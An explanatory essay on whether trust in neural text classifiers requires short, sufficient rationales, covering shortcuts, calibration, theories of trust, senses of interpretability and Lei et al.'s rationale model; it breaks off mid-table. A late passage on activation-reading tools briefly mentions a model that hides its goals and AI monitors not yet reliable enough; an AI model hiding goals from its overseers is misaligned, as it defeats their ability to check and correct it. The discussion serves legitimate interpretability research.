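# Short and Sufficient Explanations, and Whether Trust in a Neural Text Classifier Requires Them

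## What does a text classifier do, and what is it to trust one of its predictions?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, websites use them to flag toxic comments, and companies use them to sort product reviews into positive and negative. Many of the accurate ones are neural networks, whose computations involve millions of numbers, too many for a person to follow. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed that such a network should also return a *rationale*, a short selection of words from the text that is sufficient by itself to give nearly the same prediction. They had in mind settings like medicine, where people act on predictions and need to check what they are based on. Whether trust in a classifier requires a rationale of this kind depends partly on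 what the classifier computes and partly on what trust means.

### From words to a label

The plainest classifiers just add up numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, start with one called logistic regression. People first label a collection of texts by hand. A learning algorithm then uses the collection to find a weight for each feature of a text, where a feature can be the presence of a word, the number of pronouns or anything else one can count. A positive weight counts towards the positive label and a negative weight against it. To label a new text, the program adds up the weights of the features it finds (plus a constant, which can be zero) to get a score $z$, and squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

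$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Take the four-word review "slow but truly great", and let the weights be −1 for "slow", 0 for "but", +0.5 for "truly" and +2 for "great". The score is −1 + 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82. The program gives the label "positive" whenever the score exceeds 0, which is the same as whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, so this review comes out positive. Anyone can see why. "Great" did most of the work, "slow" pulled the other way, and "but" did nothing. (A human reader would probably say that "but" matters a good deal, since it tells you which half of the review carries the verdict. A plain sum has no room for that.)

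Neural classifiers can take a word's context into account, but this makes them harder to interpret. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other, so that the outputs of one layer become the features of the next. Training produces these intermediate features without anyone choosing them. The word "great" no longer has a weight of its own, because its effect depends on the words around it.

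In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify movie reviews. They gave it a review followed by two options, A for negative and B for positive, and compared only the scores it assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word. The probability of B is then the sigmoid of B's score minus A's. This final step is the same as in the toy example, with the difference in place of 1.5, but GPT-2 takes many more steps to compute that difference.

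Engineers call such a model a black box. The name is slightly inaccurate, because anyone who has the model can print every number in it. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they mean, which is why Lei and colleagues complained that a complex neural model "reveals little about its internal workings". The four-word review can serve as a simplified example of a neural model, as long as one remembers that it leaves out how words interact.

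### Accuracy and shortcuts

The usual evidence that a classifier works is its held-out accuracy, the share of correct labels on texts that its developers kept out of training. This number can mislead even when it is computed correctly. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million tweets. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" would be 99.99% accurate but would find none of the 100.

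A classifier can also have high average accuracy and still do badly on one group of texts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to detect toxic comments. It was right on 92.6% of comments overall. When they split the comments by toxicity and by which of eight demographic identities each mentioned, accuracy in the worst group was 59%.

A harder problem is that held-out texts normally come from the same place as the training texts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a support vector machine (not a neural network) that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy. On web pages about the same two subjects, half of each kind, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance. The classifier had picked up on words like "Posting", which comes from the message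 header and occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The held-out messages had headers too, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. When the researchers removed many such features and trained again, held-out accuracy fell to 88.6% while accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%. Choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse on the web pages.

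"Posting" is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is not a reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use.

A small change to the training data can create one. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in 0.3% of their training reviews, one actor always in positive reviews and another always in negative ones. Adding the second actor's name to positive test reviews then cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and adding the first actor's name to negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. In the toy example, this would be like giving an actor's name a weight of −2. Adding that name to "slow but truly great" would lower the score to −0.5 and flip the label, even though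 the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed.

Not every suspicious correlation in the data ends up in the model, though. Ravuru and Srivastava check this by experiment: a language model rewrites a text so that the suspect feature disappears while the correct label stays the same, and they measure whether the classifier's probability moves. In a dataset of sentence pairs, one pattern of words ("always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second) raised the odds of a label tenfold, and yet neither of the two classifiers they tested depended on it. On movie reviews, none of the 13 word features that they could test turned out to be a shortcut. They had expected as much, because sentiment words go with the label for the good reason that they are what the task measures. (That result comes from one model and one training run.)

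Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training still often produces classifiers that use markers of dialect as shortcuts. In their tests, a training method that favours relationships stable across several data sources suppressed these shortcuts.

### Calibration

People can safely take a probability of 0.82 literally if the model is *calibrated*. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) explains the term with an example: predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct 90% of the time. Likewise, out of a hundred reviews that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.82, about 82 are positive. To measure miscalibration, researchers group a model's predictions by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. This average, the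 calibration error, is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

Simple neural networks in the early 2000s were typically well calibrated on two-way choices. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the best networks of the day were not, and that calibration tended to get worse as networks made fewer mistakes.

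Language models have the same problem. Dhar and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 12.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.3% for Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini on a range of classification tasks. Adding more examples to the prompt usually raised accuracy but didn't reliably improve calibration. A small add-on model reduced the two errors to 4.5% and 6.1%, so much of the error is fixable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

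Good calibration doesn't require high accuracy. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models sort requests by what the user wants. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 62% of the labels right, but its calibration error was only 0.066, compared with 0.768 for the worst-calibrated model.

Even perfect calibration describes only groups of predictions, so a reader cannot use it to determine whether this particular review is one of the 82 or one of the 18. It also holds only for the kind of text it was measured on. The newsgroup classifier could have been perfectly calibrated on held-out messages and wildly overconfident on web pages.

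### What trust adds

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed, from trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it. Accuracy is evidence about the model, but it gives a moderator little help with a particular comment, which may be one the model gets wrong.

Trust also differs from reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is something a person does. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical system by accepting its predictions. A moderator who must review ten thousand comments by evening may rely on a classifier without trusting it.

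Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more exact account of the attitude than most. On their definition, a person trusts a model when the person believes that it can keep a certain *contract* and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. (They reserve the word "reliance" for something else, namely the way people depend on a stool to hold their weight, where nobody feels betrayed if it breaks.)

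Vulnerability means that a wrong output would harm the person and that the person knows it could happen. A loan officer who uses an automatic credit score is vulnerable, because a wrong score may lead to a default. Someone who reads "slow but truly great" before looking at the label is not, because she already knows the answer. This is a problem for a lot of research. Jacovi and colleagues point out that experiments that only ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task don't measure trust. They roughly estimate that only two or three of the tasks in ERASER, a benchmark for testing rationales, take enough effort and carry enough risk for a question about trust to be meaningful.

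The contract is whatever the person counts on the model to do, which might be to label texts correctly or to treat dialects equally. Jacovi and colleagues want people to say which contract they mean, because a model can satisfy one and not another. The newsgroup classifier could sort messages from those newsgroups but could not tell Christian writing from atheist writing in general, although the names of its labels suggested it could.

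Suppose a classifier is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than chance, and an explanation then shows that it does much better on some kinds of text than on others. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but a user now knows when to follow it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They add in a footnote that calibrated probabilities can have the same effect.

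A model is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust in the model is *warranted* if that ability causes the trust. One can test for this, at least in principle, by damaging the model and seeing whether trust drops. For example, setting the weight of "great" to 0 changes the review's score to −0.5, which gives the wrong label. A user who trusted the classifier for its record would begin to doubt it after a few such errors. A user who trusted it for its attractive interface would keep trusting it, so that user's trust was unwarranted even while every label was right. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way, and warranted distrust is desirable when a model can't keep its contract. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust in real people are underdeveloped.

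They trace warranted trust to two sources. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning, much as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user has to understand the model's true decision process, and that process has to match the user's idea of how to decide such things. A layman can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist problem and still not know whether the tree is sensible, in which case there is no intrinsic trust. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, performance in actual use, or a test set. Such trust is only as good as the evaluation, which has to resemble the cases in which the user will depend on the model. The test that gave 94% on newsgroup messages did not resemble those cases closely enough.

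### The claim to test

A rationale looks like a way to earn intrinsic trust. Lei and colleagues wrote that it "must be short and sufficient", and they assumed that a short selection is interpretable. They offered no theory of trust, but they began by saying that prediction without justification has limited applicability. It is easy to move from that to the stronger claim that a prediction deserves trust if, and only if, it comes with a short and sufficient explanation. This combines two claims, that such an explanation is necessary for a prediction to deserve trust and that it is enough, and either could be false while the other is true.

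The "only if" half makes such an explanation *necessary* for warranted trust. A single case of warranted trust based on track record alone would refute it, and some writers on medical AI defend trust in opaque systems on roughly these grounds. Extrinsic trust, as Jacovi and colleagues describe it, seems to allow for such cases. But the newsgroup classifier also had a good record before it was tried on web pages and did badly, so a defender of the claim can still ask how anyone would know that a record is good without looking at the reasons for the predictions.

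According to the "if" half, such an explanation is enough for trust. A counterexample would be a reader who sees a short, sufficient rationale and then trusts a model that cannot meet its contract. In the toy example, "great" alone scores 2, which gives "positive" a probability of about 0.88. A reader who sees only that word learns that the label had a sensible basis, but not that "slow" counted against it or that an actor's name would have been enough to overturn it.

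## What does "interpretability" mean when the input is text?

Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection of words is interpretable, but like most people at the time, they never defined "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers regularly called their models interpretable even though the word had "no formal technical meaning". After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the word covered several different ideas, rather than one agreed definition that nobody had written down, and tried to separate them. Most of these ideas can be applied to text, though some fit it oddly.

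### Why people want it

Lipton starts with the demand for interpretability. Scoring a classifier usually requires only its predicted labels and the correct ones, so someone who sees a good score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score doesn't measure. Lipton identifies five such aims.

The first is trust, which Lipton thinks explains little until it is defined. If trust only means confidence that the model will do well, then sufficient accuracy justifies it, and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust could also mean being comfortable handing over control, in which case it matters which texts the model gets wrong, not only how many. A spam filter that errs on messages anyone could sort still needs supervision, whereas one that errs only on messages that would also fool a person is no worse than a person.

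Another aim is to find causes. Researchers hope that the patterns in a model will suggest hypotheses about the world that they can test. A third is transferability, meaning that the model should keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat might have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach explain in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that the researchers found the problem by reading one of the models they tried, a set of human-readable rules. Accuracy on held-out patients would not have revealed it, because those with asthma had also been treated more aggressively.

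The fourth aim is informativeness. Lipton imagines a PhD student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. An advisor who just names a conference may be right, but the student can't combine that answer with what she already knows. The last aim is fairness, which includes letting people contest decisions about themselves. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation containing claims that could turn out false, and a way to change the decision if they do.

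An explanation of a text classifier can serve one of these aims and fail another. Suppose a website deletes a comment and highlights one word as the reason. The commenter can now contest the decision, perhaps by explaining that they were quoting someone, but a developer learns almost nothing about whether the filter will handle new slang. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach therefore argue that designers should first ask who needs to understand a system and for what purpose.

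### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton uses *transparency* to mean some understanding of how a model works. He distinguishes three kinds, which concern the whole model, its parts, and the way it learned.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The toy classifier for "slow but truly great" is easily simulatable because it has only four weights and one sum. A more realistic version would have a vocabulary of 30,000 words, and nobody can keep that many weights in mind. Checking one prediction is much less work, though, because it only involves the weights of the words in the text. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average about 145 words, so a person with the list of weights and a calculator could check one in perhaps 15 minutes. Lipton notes that a decision tree can likewise be enormous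 while the path to any one answer is short. So "simulatable" could mean that the model is small or that the computation is short, and a linear text classifier may satisfy only the second definition.

A linear text classifier can have far more parameters than a neural one. Lei and colleagues compared their networks with a linear model built on word pairs, which had 2.5 million parameters when trained on 260,000 reviews and 7.3 million when trained on all 1.58 million. Their preferred neural encoder had 323,000. I doubt anyone would find the network easier to follow, since its parameters act on each other's results repeatedly as it reads. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that linear models are interpretable because they are simple.

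A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The linear model does well by this standard because a reader can look up "great" and find +2. But Lipton warns against taking weights at face value. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features such as old age. Something similar happens with words. Suppose a developer adds the pair "truly great" to the toy classifier as a feature, and training then gives "great" a weight of 1.2 and the pair 0.8. The review still scores −1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.5, but "great" now seems to matter much less. Both lists of weights are correct. A weight measures only what a word adds given all the other features, which isn't quite what most readers would take it to mean.

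*Algorithmic transparency* is about training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Modern deep learning has no such guarantee. This matters to an engineer who retrains a spam filter every night, but it doesn't explain why a particular email went to the spam folder.

Lipton adds that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency.

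### Explaining without opening the model

People explain their decisions even though nobody can follow the workings of their brains. Lipton calls the equivalent in models *post-hoc interpretability*, where an explanation gives useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. The explanation can be a written justification, a picture, or a list of similar cases. For "slow but truly great", a program could search the training data for the reviews whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of this review. If it returned several glowing reviews of slow films, a reader would learn something even without seeing how the network computed its label.

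One advantage is that the developer can keep the accurate black box, but an explanation can be convincing and wrong. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another explains the strategy in words. Its developers trained the second model to match human players' explanations, so its output may sound right without describing the first model's decisions. Humans also give misleading explanations, and the essay mentions college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

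Rationales don't fit neatly into this scheme. Highlighting a phrase after an ordinary classifier has labeled the text gives a post-hoc explanation. Lei and colleagues instead built the highlighting into the model, so that one network (the selector) picks the words and another (the predictor) labels the text from those words alone. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe this as a hybrid, a complex model that developers constrain to make only easily explainable predictions. A reader of its output learns one fact about the mechanism, namely which words the predictor received. But both parts are neural networks, and the reader doesn't learn how the selector chose those words or what the predictor did with them.

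### Readable words and readable computations

When an explanation highlights words in a text, readers can easily mistake understanding the words for understanding the prediction. They understand the words because they know English, and the model may not have used them in anything like the way a reader would. This mistake is unlikely with many other kinds of data. If a bank shows a customer three of the forty numbers that went into a credit score, the customer will naturally ask what the model did with them.

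Within a few pages, Lei and colleagues use "interpretable" to describe a computation and then a phrase, and finally the word amounts to a limit on the number of words. In their introduction, they say that complex models are hard to interpret. When they define a rationale, they say that the selected words should be interpretable. They then write, "We will assume that a short selection is interpretable", and turn to making the selection sufficient while limiting its length.

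There is a good practical reason for this, since a training procedure can count words but can't easily check whether a person has understood something. They do say that it is an assumption, but it is too weak for the way the introduction uses it. Anyone can see that "great" is short without running a classifier, and five words picked at random from a review are as short as five words picked by the best possible selector, so length by itself provides no information about the model. Anything a rationale reveals about how the model reached its prediction has to come from the way the model produced the rationale and from the other requirement, sufficiency. The length limit does rule out the trivial answer of returning the whole review, which is always sufficient for its own prediction.

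In one example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale should include the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". This is easy to read, but the same sentence of the review also mentions "a limited amount of carbonation". We can't tell from the phrase whether the network took the carbonation into account but gave it little weight, or whether it would give five stars to any beer described as ruby.

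### Judging interpretability by its use

One response is to test what interpretability does for people rather than try to define it. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach credit Doshi-Velez and Kim with pointing out in 2017 that researchers tended to take a "you'll know it when you see it" attitude. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of testing. In the most demanding, real users do their real task with the system. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as guessing the model's output from its explanation. The least demanding uses no people, only a measurable stand-in such as the depth of a decision tree, and it makes most sense after human studies have validated the stand-in. The number of words in a rationale is one such stand-in.

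In an experiment, Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and others asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight features, presented either as a black box or as a linear formula with its weights visible. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the transparent model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than the other groups did. People who could see the weights were also less able to notice and correct a large mistake by the model, probably because they had too much information to deal with. These results may not carry over to highlighted phrases in a text, but they show that a model can be easy to simulate without helping people catch its errors.

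Rudin thinks people should use models that are interpretable by design, at least when the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong in some places, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, and Wortman Vaughan and Wallach agree that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and healthcare.

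That case is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of prior offences, and weaker for raw text. When both models were trained on the same 260,000 reviews, the linear model of Lei and colleagues had a squared error 77% higher than their neural encoder's. With six times as many reviews as the encoder, its error was still 15% higher. The linear model also had 7.3 million weights, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

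In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Krishnan argues that the concept is unclear when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. Ravuru and Srivastava's test of a toxicity classifier fits this argument, because they found the group of comments it handled worst by splitting up the test data, without looking inside the network. But a direct test requires someone to suspect the problem first. The researchers in the pneumonia project weren't looking for an effect of asthma, and they found it because they could read the rules. So I think Krishnan's argument holds for many known problems, but less clearly for those nobody has thought of yet.

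### Reading a network's internal activity

Many researchers now use "interpretability" for a more ambitious goal, working out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. At each position in a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. If researchers could find meaningful parts in these lists, neural networks would be decomposable after all.

Researchers disagree about how understandable single neurons are. The common view has been that they often mix unrelated concepts, so researchers have to train a second model to separate those concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but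 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds for text, networks would be much more decomposable than the common view suggests, though a person still couldn't simulate one.

In one good example of such work, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this as the standard for a good explanation, because it predicts the effect of an intervention and the prediction could have failed. They add that the test is imperfect because the features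 belong to a substitute model trained to imitate the original. This kind of analysis also takes a great deal of human effort for every prompt.

A less demanding method is to have a language model describe the activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation $h$ and writes a short English description of it. The second uses only that description to produce a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ small. The resulting systems recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations, whereas always guessing the average would recover 0%.

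This method is a lot like a rationale model. In both, one network passes a short piece of text to another, and the text is good if the second network can recover a target from it. The target is a label for a rationale model and an activation here. A rationale consists of words from the input, so a person can always read it, but the reconstruction objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be related to the activation's meaning. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both networks on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the first network for drifting too far from that style. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

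The descriptions can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. In another test, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit back into numbers and added it to the activation, which changed the rhyme about half the time. But the descriptions also contain made-up details. If the text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in it.

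Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description with two parts. One lists words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and the other gives the state's supposed purpose, making bad news gentler. The second network may need only the list to find the right activation, so the purpose, which is the actual explanation, could be false without hurting the score. Changing the purpose to say that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

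The score is somewhat sensitive to truth, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, those claims were all about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training. Both groups would treat a description as a hypothesis that needs a separate check. Šekrst and Geld worry that no such check exists for the most important cases, such as a model that hides its goals. A text classifier should be easier to check, because one can change the activation and see whether the label changes as the description predicts.

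Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less than it used to. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams are now closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim, because they judge an interpretation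 largely by what it helps people do.

| Sense of "interpretable" | What it lets a reader do | Example with text |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Work out the model's label by hand | Adding four weights for "slow but truly great" |
| Decomposable | Look up what one part contributes | Finding +2 for "great" in a list of 30,000 weights |
| Algorithmically transparent | Know that training will reach a unique solution | Retraining a linear spam filter every night |
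| Post-hoc explanation | Learn something about a prediction without following the computation | Seeing the training reviews that the network represents most similarly |
| Short built-in rationale | Read the words that the predictor received | "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" |
| Useful in a test with people | Do a particular task better | Moderators catching more wrong labels with highlights than without |
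| Readable internal activity | Form a hypothesis about an internal state and test it by changing that state | Replacing "Texas" with "California" and getting "Sacramento" |

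## How does a model learn to give a short and sufficient rationale?

The most direct way to teach a program to give rationales is to show it examples that people have marked. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced rationales of this kind in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, though their aim was more accurate labels rather than explanations. Lei and colleagues trained a model to select rationales without marked examples, using only texts and their ratings. The only guidance on which words to select was that the selection should be short and sufficient for the prediction.

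### Rationales marked by hand

Zaidan and colleagues had people highlight the phrases in a movie review that would persuade someone to see the film, or to stay away if the review was negative. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with eight or nine phrases in a typical one. For each phrase they made a copy of the review without it, which they called a contrast example. Then they trained a linear classifier with an extra demand, that deleting a highlighted phrase should make it less confident. If $s(x)$ is the score of a positive review and $s(v)$ the score of its contrast example, the demand is

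$$s(x) - s(v) \geq \mu$$

where $\mu$ is a margin that the researchers tune. In the toy review "slow but truly great", deleting "truly great" lowers the score from 1.5 to −1, a gap of 2.5. If a classifier relied on an actor's name elsewhere in the review, deleting the phrase would change nothing, and training would penalise that.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of the reviews still gave 91.7%. Adding highlights roughly doubled the time it took to label a review for three of the four people timed, and more than quadrupled it for the fourth.

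People didn't agree on how much to highlight. The four averaged anywhere from 5 to 11 phrases per review, although at least three quarters of each person's phrases overlapped with someone else's. More surprisingly, a classifier trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on everything except those phrases. So a selection that would convince a human reader may be a poor substitute for the text when it comes to training a classifier. (Part of the reason may be that the researchers tested both classifiers on full reviews, which look very different from a handful of phrases.)

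*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) used the same kind of data to train a neural network. The network estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale and gives the likely ones more weight. It classified 90.4% of movie reviews correctly, compared with 85.6% for a plain network, and it can show its top-ranked sentences to the user. But it needs training texts in which people have marked the rationales, and most tasks have no such texts.

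### Two networks

Lei and colleagues call the selector the generator and the predictor the encoder. The selector goes through the whole review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection. The program then makes a random draw for each word. The result is a list of binary choices $z = (z_1, \dots, z_l)$, where $z_t$ is 1 if word $t$ is in the rationale and 0 if it isn't. In the simpler version of the model the draws are independent once the text is given:

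$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p(z_t \mid x)$$

In the other version, each choice also depends on earlier choices, so the selector can learn to continue a phrase it has started.

The predictor turns the chosen words into a rating between 0 and 1. Apart from its shortened input, it is an ordinary neural classifier, and a developer can use a different architecture for it.

Both networks start untrained on the task. The selector learns which words are useful only from how well the predictor does with them, and the predictor learns only from the words the selector picks. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem.

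### What a rationale costs

Training lowers a single number, the cost of a selection. For one rating $y$, and with $f(z,x)$ for the predictor's output, it is

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \big(f(z,x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The squared error is meant to make the rationale sufficient. The next term adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ for every chosen word, and the last adds $\lambda_2$ for every switch between chosen and unchosen text, which steers the selector toward phrases rather than scattered words.

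The target $y$ is the reviewer's own rating. A rationale is supposed to give nearly the same prediction as the full text, but the training objective does not compare the two predictions. It rewards words that lead to the correct rating, and this is only one of several senses of "sufficient".

The main experiment set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ and tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004. At $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, selecting five adjacent words in the middle of a review adds a penalty of $5\lambda_1$ for the words and $4\lambda_1$ for the two switches, or 0.0027 in total. Selecting five isolated words involves ten switches, which raises the penalty to $25\lambda_1$, or 0.0075. The best network with access to the full text had an average squared error of 0.0087, which corresponds to missing the rating by about half a star out of five. Scattering the five words therefore lowers the total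 loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.0048, over half of the full-text network's error.

The switching penalty also affects what readers see. Leaving out a useless word between two useful ones lowers the total penalty by $\lambda_1$, but the two added switches raise it by $4\lambda_1$. Filling a gap of up to three words therefore gives a lower penalty than skipping it, so some highlighted words are in the rationale only because they connect useful ones.

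The toy classifier can stand in for the predictor to show how the terms combine. Suppose the reviewer's verdict on "slow but truly great" was positive, so that $y = 1$:

| Chosen words | Predicted probability of "positive" | Squared error | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.27 | 0.5344 | 0.0009 | 0.5353 |
| great | 0.88 | 0.0142 | 0.0009 | 0.0151 |
| truly great | 0.92 | 0.0058 | 0.0012 | 0.0070 |
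| slow but truly great | 0.82 | 0.0333 | 0.0012 | 0.0345 |

"Truly great" has the lowest cost. It beats "great" because the extra word improves the prediction by more than it adds to the penalty. It also beats the full review, which has the same penalty of 0.0012 because it has no switches. The full review has a higher cost because it contains "slow", which counts against the correct label, so leaving out contrary evidence lowers the cost.

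### Learning from random draws

A program could compute the training objective for all 16 possible selections from a four-word review, but an average beer review has 145 words and more than $10^{43}$ possible selections, too many to check. Ordinary neural training doesn't work either, because it relies on how the objective responds to tiny adjustments. Each word is either in the rationale or out of it, so the selection can't be adjusted slightly.

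Lei and colleagues get around this by adjusting the probabilities. The expected cost is the sum, over all selections, of each selection's probability times its cost. Only the probabilities depend on the selector's parameters $\theta$. Since the derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, the gradient of the expected cost is itself an average over selections:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

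The program can estimate an average by sampling. It draws a few selections, computes the loss for each, and lowers each selection's probability with a weight equal to its loss. If it draws the selections "slow" and "great" from the toy review, the weight for "slow" is about 35 times the weight for "great". The probabilities must add up to 1, so making "slow" less likely leaves more probability for better selections. The predictor is easier to train because, once the words are fixed, its output changes smoothly with its own parameters.

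This technique, a version of an older algorithm called REINFORCE, is noisy because the loss is computed for the selection as a whole. A useless word selected next to "great" gets the same credit as "great" does. In the beer experiment, the selector chose poorly for the first few passes through the data and then improved sharply.

### The beer reviews

The data came from BeerAdvocate, a website with about 1.5 million reviews in which users rate a beer overall and also rate its appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. For 994 of the reviews, people had also labeled which aspect each sentence is about. Lei and colleagues used these only for testing.

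A beer that smells good usually tastes good too, and the average correlation between two ratings was 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the smell rating quite well from a sentence about taste. To reduce this correlation, the researchers predicted each aspect's rating from the other ratings and kept the reviews where that prediction was furthest off. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because its rating was still too closely correlated with the overall rating.

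They compared their model with a linear model, from which they took the features with the highest weights, and with an attention model. An attention model computes a weight for every word and bases its prediction on the weighted average, so the words with the most weight can serve as a rationale. All the methods selected about 13–14% of the text for appearance and 7% for smell and palate, which is some 10 to 20 words. The table gives the precision of each, in percent:

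| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
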